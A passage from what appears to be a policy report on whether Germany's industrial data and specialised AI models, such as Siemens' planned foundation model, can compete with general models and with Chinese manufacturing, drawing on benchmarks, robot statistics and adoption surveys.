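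## Whether industrial data and specialised models give a lasting advantage

Germany's rivals can afford specialised models too, so any lasting lead has to come from training data that others lack and that stay valuable as general models improve. In January 2026 Chancellor Merz told the World Economic Forum that Germany has one of the world's largest pools of industrial data, DW reported. The word "pool" is misleading because thousands of companies hold these data separately and few share them.

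### What industrial data consist of

Machine data are timestamped readings, such as motor current, vibration and temperature. Process data record how a company made a product and how it turned out, for example the furnace temperature and the inspector's verdict. Design data include 3D models, circuit diagrams, simulation results and the programs that control machines.

Machine data takes up the most space, but most of it contains little information. A vibration sensor that takes 20,000 two-byte readings a second produces about 1.3 terabytes a year. If each of the 2,000 bottling machines in the earlier example has one, the total is 2.5 petabytes a year. If a bearing fails on each machine once in five years, a year of recordings contains only about 400 failures. With 20 types of bearing, that is an average of 20 examples of each.

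With so few failures, companies struggle to tell whether a model works. If it catches 18 out of 20 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. If it catches 360 out of 400, the range narrows to about 87 to 93 percent. Pooling data would therefore help companies test their models as well as train them.

Many failures also lack a usable label. A technician who replaces a bearing may write only "machine repaired", and an engineer then has to work out from spare-parts invoices what broke and when. Differences in data format are another obstacle. If one manufacturer stores every vibration reading and another stores only ten-minute averages, nobody can recover the missing detail from the averages.

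Secrecy is harder to solve with software. The power consumption of a bottling line shows how much the customer produces and when the line stands still. These data are also often held by the customer rather than the company that built the machine. Koerte of Siemens told Forsdick that the pharmaceutical, car and chemical companies that have operated in Europe for decades have the data. Krüger's hopes for the Mittelstand's records depend partly on what those customers allow.

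### Attempts to share the data

The German car industry's main attempt to share data is Catena-X, a network that carmakers, suppliers and software companies started in 2021. Each company keeps its data on its own computers rather than in a central store, and software checks who is requesting data and on what terms before sending it. Companies can use the network to trace a faulty part or add up the carbon emissions of a component. Manufacturing-X, a federally funded programme, extends the approach to machine building and other industries.

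This design addresses companies' need for secrecy by letting them share as little as possible. That works for a recall, where a carmaker needs only the numbers of the affected parts. But training a model takes thousands of complete records, including embarrassing records of failures, and a network built for small, well-defined exchanges gives companies no reason to share them.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines rights over the data those machines generate. A drinks company, for example, can demand the data from its bottling machines and have the manufacturer pass them to another firm, such as an independent repair service. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the data. Recipients may use the data to offer a competing service but not to develop a competing machine.

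This is awkward for a machine builder that wants to make its money from services. The company in the earlier example earned €10 million a year by predicting failures, but the Act lets its customers give the same data to a rival. Because the law makes industrial data easier to use but harder to keep exclusive, German industry as a whole probably gains, while an individual machine builder may lose.

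In September 2025, Siemens formed an alliance with the machine-tool makers Grob, Trumpf, Chiron and Heller, the British company Renishaw, the Voith Group and a laboratory at RWTH Aachen. It announced that they would systematically exchange engineering, manufacturing and machine data to train AI for industry (Siemens, 2025). Siemens says the partners anonymise the machine data (*Machine manufacturers join forces*, 2025). This protects customers, but it could also remove context that a model needs. For example, the load on a cutting tool is hard to interpret without knowing which metal it was cutting.

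Companies that contribute data get access to Siemens' model and can request new uses for it, Koerte told Forsdick. They keep ownership of the data, and Siemens uses it only for training. This offer is more concrete than Merz's appeal to the Mittelstand, though the model is still unfinished. Koerte didn't say how many companies had accepted or how much data they had contributed, so it is unclear whether Siemens has a few useful datasets or a collection no rival could match. The number of labelled failures in the data would be a better guide to its value than its total size.

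### Siemens' Industrial Foundation Model

Siemens presented its plan for the model at the Hannover Messe in spring 2025. According to the trade site Motion and Mechatronics, Siemens wants the model to understand complex 2D diagrams, 3D models and time series (readings in time order), which existing AI handled poorly. The head of the project describes the aim as a model that understands the "language of engineering" (Segall, 2025, *Industrial Foundation Models Are Transforming Engineering and Manufacturing*).

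Developers can train a model on industrial data much as they train a language model. They cut a vibration recording into short stretches, a 3D drawing of a part into surfaces and a control program into words, and turn each piece into numbers. Then they hide some of the pieces and adjust the model until it predicts them well. A model trained on a gearbox's drawing, control program and vibrations together might link a particular vibration to a particular worn gear. General models have had little chance to learn such links because companies rarely publish all three kinds of data.

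Siemens has described the model's training in two conflicting ways. On its software blog, Siemens calls it a large generative model like GPT but "specifically fine-tuned for the industrial world", which suggests that Siemens trained an existing model further. Promotional text on the website of NAA, a British car-industry group, says the model is "built from the ground up with industrial DNA". Perhaps Siemens trains new components for sensor data and geometry and attaches them to an existing language model, in which case both descriptions are partly true.

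Whether Siemens adapts a general model or builds one from scratch affects how long an advantage could last. If it adapts a general model, it can switch to a better one next year and repeat only the last stage of training. Building from scratch would make it more independent of the general developers, but it would have to pay for every improvement that others get from them.

In October 2026, eighteen months after the presentation, the model was still in development. Koerte's claim that it could shorten engineering cycles by up to 40 percent is therefore a forecast, and an ambitious one. In a 100-day project, for example, engineers might spend 50 days designing, programming and writing documents, and 50 days waiting for prototypes, tests and approvals. If AI sped up only the engineers' work, it would have to cut the 50 days of work to 10 to shorten the project by 40 percent.

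### Koerte's case against language models

Koerte's statement that language models don't work in engineering and production was reasonable when Siemens started the project. In *Industrial GenAI*, a slide presentation from April 2025, Busch (2025) wrote that general models lacked industrial knowledge, support for geometry and time series, safe links to confidential data, and any guarantee of correct output. The following month, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) tested four language models on over 100 questions from real production settings. The models handled basic reasoning about time and structure, but struggled with abstract reasoning, formal modelling and context-dependent engineering logic.

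The models have changed a great deal in the year and a half since then. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and showed a car transmission that the model had built in FreeCAD, a free program for designing parts (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The example shows that a language model can produce geometry by operating the software an engineer would use, but a picture of a transmission is no evidence that its gears would hold up on the road.

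A language model's ability to use engineering software also weakens the argument that words are too imprecise. Suppose an engineer asks for a bracket that can carry 500 kilograms. The model can write the commands that draw the bracket, run a conventional program that calculates the stress and, if the stress is 20 percent too high, thicken the metal and try again. The stress figure comes from the conventional program, so the model doesn't have to make one up. The model can still use the wrong load or leave out a bolt hole, so a person has to check the assumptions.

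A specialised network has the same problem, because engineers also have to check its best designs with conventional software, and in both cases the precision comes mainly from that checking.

Siemens is less strict than Koerte. The company uses several small and large language models "all the time", according to DQ India's *Siemens paving way to data- and AI-driven future of the industry*. In November, Siemens announced a system in which an engineer describes a task in writing and AI agents design a 3D-printable robot gripper for it. It also sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which carries out automation work from start to finish. Siemens offers it to more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, its software for programming factory controllers.

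These products contain a good deal of Siemens' own engineering, so they don't prove that a general model alone would be enough. They do suggest that Koerte meant language models by themselves. That narrower claim may still hold for many tasks, but it doesn't support the conclusion that industry needs a separate kind of model.

### A general developer on a Mercedes line

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that controls robots according to written instructions. Google DeepMind and the American robot maker Apptronik tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart.

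Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

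The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily pointed out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that the companies have not published how many attempts they made, how long the robot worked or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 80 to 99 percent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent.

Even if the 96 percent success rate were well established, it would be too low for a robot working alone. At 72 parts an hour, the pace of the Figure robot in Spartanburg, it would fail about once every 21 minutes. If a container holds ten brackets and the 96 percent applies to each bracket, only two containers in three would be free of errors. The result is also a poor predictor of performance on other jobs. The new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93 percent of the time, up from zero for its predecessor,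 but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52 percent of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

For the German strategy, the time spent on further training matters more than the percentage. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of it and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had announced a smaller model that can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. If a few weeks of training or a few hours of data are enough, a decade of factory records gives German companies little protection against American developers.

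Those records are mostly the wrong kind of data for teaching robots to handle objects. The motor current of a bottling machine doesn't show how a hand should grasp a bracket. Robots learn that largely from demonstrations, often hundreds for a single task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key to require a sense of force, but a company without force sensors managed it by using more video demonstrations. Anyone with a robot and enough staff time can record such demonstrations.

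Gemini Robotics 2.5 is nevertheless a specialised model, built by a developer of general ones. Its success is evidence that specialised training is still worthwhile, but also that an American company can do the training and find a German manufacturer willing to provide the factory.

### Language models in control of robots

A harder test for the German view is whether a general model can control a robot without being specially trained to do so. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis connected language models to a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, and gave them ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

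In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. None put all the laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack.

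Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at the task closest to factory work, which was fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in. With so few attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent. The test was also simulated, so the parts were never oily or bent. But a language model that can fit parts at all is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models don't work in production.

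Other tests compare the two kinds of model more directly, with mixed results:

| Test | General language model | Alternative | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColiseum, instructions and space | ahead | specialised robot models | simulation |
| RoboColiseum, general manipulation | behind | the specialised model Paimon | simulation |
| Toropov, choosing objects | 90 percent | 30 percent with conventional control software | real robot with two arms |
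| Playground's index | first and second place | best specialised model third or lower | several benchmarks |

In RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 percent overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The specialised model Paimon beat all four language models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a language model recognised a cooking pot but held it badly. After being instructed to take the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

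This small result came from giving the model one sentence of practical knowledge it lacked. If much of what a German engineer knows about a machine can also be written as instructions, a company can use that knowledge with any general model and keep it private, without pooling data or waiting for Siemens. Skills that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to push a connector, would still need demonstrations or touch sensors.

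*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) used a real robot, but compared GPT-6 Astra with conventional software rather than a trained robot model. Astra's 90 percent success rate also depended on letting it look and choose the movements itself. When it had to pick from a list of prepared movements described in words, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time, even on an easier test.

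The rate of improvement threatens specialised models more than any of these scores. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates control models by their odds of beating an older robot model called π0. The best score rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. In those three months, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent, though most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

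Speed and cost give specialised models some protection. In one set of RoboColiseum trials, a task took a language model 32.5 minutes on average, while the Figure robot in Spartanburg placed a part every 50 seconds. Each attempt in Toropov's test cost about $5, compared with roughly 35 cents a part for the newer Figure robots. The tasks differ, so these comparisons are rough. If the price of a given ability fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for other tests, the $5 would drop to 38 cents within a year. If it fell 40 percent a year, as Zhu found for list prices, the same drop would take more than five years.

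Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the job. This resembles the division of labour at Mercedes. Most participants at IROS, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to share the work this way, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

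The same article reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said his team put GPT-6 Astra into its existing control system the day the model appeared and overnight reached about 99 percent on all its benchmarks. The better general model made the team's own work more useful. A German company can benefit in the same way if it builds its data, checks and controllers around a model it can replace, but it is more exposed if its main product is the model itself. Siemens is also developing robot foundation models to unpack component reels (Daws, 2026, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*). That task is close enough to the one at Mercedes that Google could become a direct competitor.

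### Gupta's strike in Poland

Gupta of BMW expects industrial AI to mature only when models can reason about cause and effect. In an example he gave DW, managers facing a strike in Poland would want to see the expected effect of changing suppliers, shifting capacity to other plants or adopting a new staffing plan.

A model that learns only correlations can give dangerously wrong advice here. Suppose a carmaker has a backup supplier outside Poland and looks at 200 weeks of records (the figures are invented, with output as a percentage of the plan):

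| Type of week | With backup supplier | Output | Without backup supplier | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted | 40 weeks | 80% | 10 weeks | 60% |
| Normal | 10 weeks | 96% | 140 weeks | 96% |
| All | 50 weeks | 83.2% | 150 weeks | 93.6% |

In disrupted weeks, using the backup supplier raised output by 20 points. But managers called on it mainly when something had already gone wrong, so output was about ten points lower in weeks with the backup than in weeks without it. A company relying on a simple model would therefore wrongly avoid the supplier.

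Statisticians distinguish between seeing that a company used the backup and making it do so, which they call an intervention. To estimate the effect of an intervention, they compare like with like and then weight each type of week by how common it is:

Expected output if we do X = sum over types of week of (share of that type × average output with X in that type)

A quarter of the weeks were disrupted, so always using the backup would give 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 96 = 92 percent, and never using it would give 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 96 = 87 percent. The backup therefore raises the result by five points, although it first appeared to lower it by ten.

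The calculation works only if the company recorded which weeks were disrupted and if nothing else affected both the managers' decision and the output. The managers may, for example, have used the backup only in milder disruptions, when output would have held up better anyway. The records alone can't rule that out. Someone who knows the business has to specify what influences what, which is one reason engineers' knowledge could remain valuable even if the data lose value.

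Gupta's claim is still too broad. AI already saves work in inspecting welds and checking car bodies for collisions, and neither task requires a new kind of causal model. Planners can also use a simulation of a production line to predict the effects of interventions, because its builders have programmed how one station affects the next. For example, they can remove a supplier's parts and see which stations stop. Siemens already tests its scheduling agents' plans this way in Erlangen.

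The simulation usually lacks data from outside the factory. To predict the effects of a strike in Poland, BMW would need to know how much stock its suppliers hold, which of them buy from the same steelworks and how quickly each could raise output. A network such as Catena-X could carry this information, so better data sharing may help with Gupta's problem sooner than a breakthrough in causal AI.

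Companies can also run experiments to produce data on cause and effect. If a factory chooses at random which shifts use a higher furnace temperature, a difference in scrap is probably due to the temperature. These trials use up material and time. A software company without a factory can't run them, but rivals with factories can, including China's many manufacturers.

### American competitors for the same field

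Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Siemens' plan put it in competition with Google and Nvidia, which were betting that they could adapt their huge general models to industry. The test at Mercedes suggests that Google's approach works for robots. Nvidia has since also become Siemens' partner.

Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's start-up for AI in engineering, aims more directly at Siemens' customers. Koerte told Forsdick that "speed is of the essence" but that Siemens was well placed, mainly because of its long-standing relationships with manufacturers and its large number of installed machines.

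Prometheus can buy some of what it lacks. In the earlier example, recording 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations cost €360,000 in wages. A tenth of the start-up's reported $6.2 billion would pay for nearly 1,500 such collections. It can produce simulation data just as easily by renting computers and running the conventional software everyone else uses. It can also hire experienced engineers, including German ones.

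Records of slow wear are harder to buy. If a bearing lasts five years, a newcomer has to wait, run accelerated tests that only approximate real use, or get records from a company that already has them. Prometheus could also take the last option. Siemens' partners keep ownership of their data, so unless their contracts forbid it, they could offer the same records to an American firm with a better model. The Data Act bars some of the largest platform companies from receiving machine data through the rights it creates, but this ban does not apply to start-ups.

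German companies therefore have the strongest advantage where their customers have reasons not to share the data elsewhere and a rival would need years of operation to collect it. Predicting failures in specialised machines fits this description well, unlike teaching a robot to pick brackets.

### A test of the German premise

The published comparisons mix different models, tasks and amounts of help, so they can't show how much German data are worth. A better test would compare three versions of the same strong general model. The first would work alone, the second would have the company's manuals, written know-how and engineering software, and the third would also be trained further on records pooled from many companies. A specialised model trained from scratch, if Siemens has one, could be added to the comparison.

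Independent engineers would give every version the same jobs from factories whose data had not been used in training. The jobs could include predicting which bearing will fail, writing a control program and redesigning a part to a given strength. The engineers would count missed failures, false alarms, programs that stop a machine, hours of human correction and cost. They would need about 430 jobs of each type for each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 90 and 95 percent.

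They would have to repeat the test with every new generation of general models. If the third version kept its lead over the second, pooled data would be a lasting advantage and Merz would be right to press companies to share. If the second caught up with the third, German know-how would still be valuable, but each company could use it privately with a model from anywhere. If the first caught up with both, the records would have lost most of their value for AI, and Germany would have to compete on its machines and on how quickly its factories adopt AI.

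## Whether German factories can keep pace with Chinese ones

Germany chose industrial AI partly because the Americans were too far ahead in chatbots. That reasoning doesn't work against China, which has far more factories, machine builders and engineers than Germany. If general models make German records less valuable, how quickly factories adopt AI will matter even more, and China's government is aiming for rapid adoption.

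### The "AI Plus" programme

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its plan for spreading AI through the economy, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The plan's targets are for adoption of AI agents and "smart terminal devices" to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so these targets are a poor guide to AI adoption in factories.

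The factory targets are in a second plan, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these goals for 2027:

- three to five general models in deep use in manufacturing, with specialised models for every sector
- 1,000 high-level AI agents for industry
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
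- 500 typical applications that other companies can copy
- 1,000 companies that serve as examples

Germans debate whether to build general models or specialised ones. The Chinese ministries want both, and they want developers to combine them.

Most of these targets are hard to judge because they count things such as agents even if hardly anyone uses them. Jiangsu province plans around 100 industrial datasets by 2027, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026). That one province could meet the national target for datasets suggests that the target is modest or the standard for a "high-quality" dataset is loose. China's plan for its car industry has better targets. According to MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, the plan aims to raise labour productivity by 10 percent from its 2025 level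 and shorten development and delivery times by 20 percent by 2027. MERICS also found that small parts suppliers were holding the industry back, a problem familiar to German carmakers.

The practical help for small companies may matter more than the targets. The ministries encourage local governments to hand out vouchers for computing power and AI models, and they want to send teams of experts to industrial parks. Berlin does not yet offer such vouchers, but they would be cheap. One worth €30,000 would pay for the computing in the earlier robot example, and 1,000 of them would cost €30 million.

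In October, MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said the ministry was already drafting further policies to bring AI into the whole manufacturing chain, according to Xinhua's *China mulls policies to accelerate smart manufacturing* (2026).

### German parts in Chinese robots

MERICS's *Embodied AI*, published in April 2026, describes a possible future that would be uncomfortable for Germany. ("Embodied AI" is the usual Chinese term for roughly what German officials call physical AI.) In this scenario, smart robots made in China with German and Japanese components work by themselves in unlit factories, producing the cars and other goods that German and Japanese companies used to make best. China could then replace the imported components with its own.

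Germany already supplies some robot parts. Schaeffler, a German company, and two Japanese companies make 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. These screws convert a motor's rotation into movement along a line. Schaeffler therefore gains from a robot boom that could hurt the German carmakers it also supplies. Germany also depends on China for the strong rare-earth magnets in robot motors, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths and these magnets in April 2025.

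MERICS also finds weaknesses on the Chinese side. Nvidia and other foreign companies dominate the software for training and controlling robots, so Chinese robot makers depend on the American company Nvidia much as German ones do. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's FANUC still lead in the most precise industrial robots. Chinese humanoids have trouble with cables and small parts, and the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says they are only half as efficient as people. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, compared with more than 500,000 industrial robots a year.

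Price is another obstacle. A Chinese securities firm calculated that a humanoid robot should cost no more than 160,000 yuan, because a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the robot should pay for itself in two years. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about €36,000 to €62,500. If they are only half as efficient as a worker, the price limit for a robot working a single shift drops to 80,000 yuan.

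The same calculation gives a different result in Germany. If a factory worker there costs €70,000 a year, a robot half as efficient saves €35,000 a year, or €70,000 over two years. That is more than even the more expensive Chinese humanoids cost. Installation, repairs and supervision could use up the difference, but high wages make Germany a better market for these robots than China. Neura would then have to compete in its home market with a humanoid that costs more than the Chinese ones.

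China also has about 150 companies making humanoid robots, and a government official has publicly warned of overcapacity. Many of these companies will probably fail. That may not help German competitors much, since Chinese electric-car makers went through a price war and came out with cheap cars to export. MERICS thinks robots could follow the same course, although it considers Europe "still very much in the game".

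### Robots installed and robots per worker

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than 14 times as many as German factories, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's worldwide association. But Germany was still well ahead in robots per worker in 2024, the latest year with figures, according to the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*.

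| Measure | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | fewer than 25,000 |
| Change from 2024 | +20 percent | −8 percent |
| Share of world installations | 59 percent | about 4 percent |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 449 |
| Growth of that density | 17 percent in 2024 | 5 percent a year since 2019 |

A year earlier, the IFR had put China at 470 robots per 10,000 workers, ahead of Germany. It then switched to new Chinese employment data that counted many more workers, and China fell to 22nd place. Comparisons that still use the old ranking therefore overstate China's robot density.

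If both countries kept up the growth rates in the table, China would overtake Germany in robot density around 2033. China's government wants to double the country's density by 2030, but even twice the 2024 figure would be 332, well below Germany's current level.

Germany installs slightly more new robots per manufacturing worker than China. The IFR's figures imply that China has about 120 million manufacturing workers, which gives roughly 30 new robots per 10,000 workers in 2025. Germany has about 7 million, which gives about 35. But many of the German robots replace old ones, while most of the Chinese ones are additional. The number of robots per worker in Germany can also rise simply because factories cut jobs and keep their robots.

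Robot installations fell less in Germany than in the EU as a whole, where they dropped 11 percent, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). In China the car industry alone installed 78,900 robots, 38 percent more than the year before and three times as many as all German industries together. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the source of that figure, also reports that foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27 percent, against 15 percent for Chinese makers. Some of this growth may reach German companies, though Kuka, the best-known German robot maker, has belonged to the Chinese company Midea for almost a decade.

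None of these statistics measure AI. Most industrial robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. A factory full of them has the mechanics and electronics that AI can later control, but it may not use any AI today.

### How many companies use AI

The Industry 4.0 Barometer 2026 is the survey people quote most as evidence of a Chinese lead. The consulting firm MHP produces it with Johann Kranz, a professor at LMU Munich. MHP sells digitalisation projects, so it benefits when German managers worry about falling behind. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *China races ahead in AI-driven manufacturing* (2026), 71 percent of respondents in China use AI partly or fully in production, compared with 57 percent in the United States and 37 percent in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

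MHP surveyed 1,206 people from industrial companies in several countries, including 200 in China and 200 in the German-speaking region. With samples of that size, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so China's lead in the survey is too large to be due to chance. But the respondents may not be typical of industry. Nearly a quarter work in IT, and 13 percent come from the information and communication technology sector, where AI is easier to use than in a foundry. A company that "partly" uses AI may also have only a single camera on one production line.

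Other surveys mostly ask about any use of AI, which includes an office worker drafting letters with a chatbot. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, covers companies with at least ten employees. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reports a higher figure. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026), from the German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne, covers industry and closely related services and reports the highest figure. For China, Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026) reports a figure from MIIT, and *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) reports one from a state research centre.

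| Source | Who | What counts | Germany (percent) | China (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destatis | companies with 10 or more employees | any AI | 37 | no figure |
| Bitkom | companies | any AI | 57 | no figure |
| Engels and Scheufen | industry and related services | any AI | 61 | no figure |
| Xinhua, from MIIT | larger manufacturers | any AI | no figure | more than 30 |
| 马 and 汪 | manufacturing | AI in key applications | no figure | 34.2 |
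| Controls, Drives & Automation, from MHP | people in industrial companies | AI in production, partly or fully | 37, with Austria and Switzerland | 71 |

The two figures of 37 match by coincidence. Destatis counts companies in many sectors that use AI for any purpose, while MHP counts people who report AI in production.

The Chinese government's figures are less than half of MHP's for China. The government has no obvious reason to understate its success, so MHP probably reached unusually advanced companies, or its respondents rated themselves generously. On the government figures alone, it isn't clear that China leads. But a German company that only uses a free chatbot counts as an AI user, while the Chinese research centre counts "key applications" in manufacturing. Half of the German users in the IW survey use only free tools. Without them, the share falls from 61 to about 30 percent, close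 to the Chinese figures.

China probably leads in production, though by an unknown margin. MHP also found that 84 percent of respondents in China use digital twins in logistics, twice the share in the German-speaking region. Germany is catching up quickly by its own measure. Destatis found a rise of 11 percentage points in a year, from 26 to 37 percent, while the Chinese research centre found a rise of 5.5 points. Settling the question would require asking manufacturers of the same size in both countries how many of their production lines would slow down or stop without AI.

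### Testing Gupta's remark

The Chinese robot maker JAKA Robotics made the kind of early release that Gupta of BMW contrasted with German perfectionism. Its robot at a headlight factory at first needed 105 seconds to handle each bin, but only 28 after engineers improved it on site. JAKA also says it cut the time for setting up a new task from 12 months to 57 days. Xinhua got these figures from the company's stand at a trade fair, so the factory was presumably one of its better cases.

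By contrast, Ruilijie, a metal company in Qingdao that makes front panels for washing machines, prepared carefully before introducing an AI programming system for its production. A team of 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). The system now saves more than 3 million yuan a year. If each person cost 80,000 yuan for the year, the preparation alone would have cost 6.4 million yuan, or about two years of savings.

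Pilot projects stall in China as well as in Germany. MERICS reports that most Chinese humanoid robots are still in small trials, usually doing limited auxiliary tasks.

Many German companies never get as far as a pilot. Two-thirds of workplaces did not use AI in the second half of 2025, and 88 percent of those saw no suitable use for it, according to *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* from the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. Some of them may be right, but managers who have never seen a similar company use AI are badly placed to judge. Companies that rely on free tools, which Engels and Scheufen warn can put trade secrets at risk, are hardly perfectionists. Gupta's description fits German companies that develop and sell AI better than it fits the many that could use it.

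Whether perfectionism is a mistake depends on what an error costs. Suppose an inspection system would save a factory €20,000 a month, but today's version lets through 20 more faulty parts a month than the finished one would. If the next station catches each faulty part at a cost of €50, the errors cost €1,000 a month and the factory should start using the system now. If the parts go into brakes and each fault costs €5,000 in repairs and recalls, the errors cost €100,000 a month and the factory should wait for the finished version. The break-even point is €1,000 a fault. German manufacturers make a lot of products whose faults cost more than that, so some of their caution is sensible. Caution is less justified in planning, where a person can reject a bad schedule before it does any harm.

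### What the AI Act changes for machine makers

The EU's AI Act applies its strict rules to less factory AI than people tend to claim, whether they see the Act as a selling point or complain that it slows them down. The Act treats AI as high-risk mainly when it has a safety function in a product that needs an outside safety check, or when it serves a sensitive purpose such as managing workers. A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close can qualify as high-risk, but a model that finds bad welds or predicts bearing failures normally doesn't.

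Machine makers objected most to the overlap between the EU's AI rules and its Machinery Regulation, which already covered software with a safety function. A manufacturer therefore faced two laws for the same system. In July 2025 the chief executives of Siemens and SAP publicly called on the EU to revise the AI rules.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to August 2028 and left AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission can add requirements for AI. These changes address most of the complaint about duplication, but they also weaken the sales argument, because a machine builder can't advertise compliance with rules that no longer apply directly to its machines. A buyer in Brazil or India may still value a European safety certificate, but European machines carried such certificates long before the AI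 Act.

Chinese machines sold in the EU have to meet the same rules under the AI Act as German ones, so the Act does not protect German manufacturers from Chinese competition. A Chinese manufacturer that complies can also claim to be trustworthy. The Act can hardly be the main obstacle to adoption for the 88 percent of non-users who see no use for AI.

### The extra percentage point

The Economy Ministry forecasts at least one extra percentage point of growth a year from 2026, according to DW. The forecast assumes widespread use of AI in industry, which Germany has not yet achieved.

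The new adoption figures allow a rough check. In 2026, 11 percent of companies were using AI but had not been a year earlier. If these companies account for 11 percent of the economy, AI would have to raise their output by about 9 percent in its first year to add one percentage point to national growth. Large companies adopt AI earlier than small ones, so the newcomers may account for a larger share. If they account for 20 percent of the economy, their output would have to rise by 5 percent. Existing users could also add to growth by using AI more heavily. But if half the newcomers have only a free chatbot, gains of this size in the first year are very unlikely.

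The International Labour Organization reported larger gains in September, according to Xinhua, with production efficiency rising 20 to 30 percent at some Chinese manufacturers that had adopted AI. That range leaves out any adopters that gained nothing, so it does not show the typical gain.

Independent estimates for whole economies vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by at most about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He counted only the tasks that AI could do or help with at the time, and it can do far more now. OECD economists that year estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States. For Germany, the IAB and its partners estimated 0.8 points a year over 15 years.

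The ministry's figure is slightly higher than the most optimistic of these estimates, all three of which cover the whole economy. Germany might come close to it after several years if offices, hospitals and shops also used AI well. But the figure is much too high as a forecast for AI in industry alone from 2026.

### What Germany has lost in China

German goods exports to China fell by 9.3 percent in 2025 to €81.8 billion. That was 23 percent, or about €24 billion a year, below the 2022 peak. Car exports fell by 66 percent over the same period. These figures are from Rhodium Group's *Germany's "China Shock" Revisited*, published in February 2026. If the average decline continued, exports to China would drop to about €63 billion by 2028, less than Germany sells to Austria or Switzerland.

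Chinese products became better while Beijing encouraged buyers to replace imports and large German companies moved production to China. Demand in China weakened while factories there kept expanding, so prices fell. Many Chinese drivers now prefer Chinese cars. Andrew Small of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Martin that the German and Chinese economies used to complement each other and now compete.

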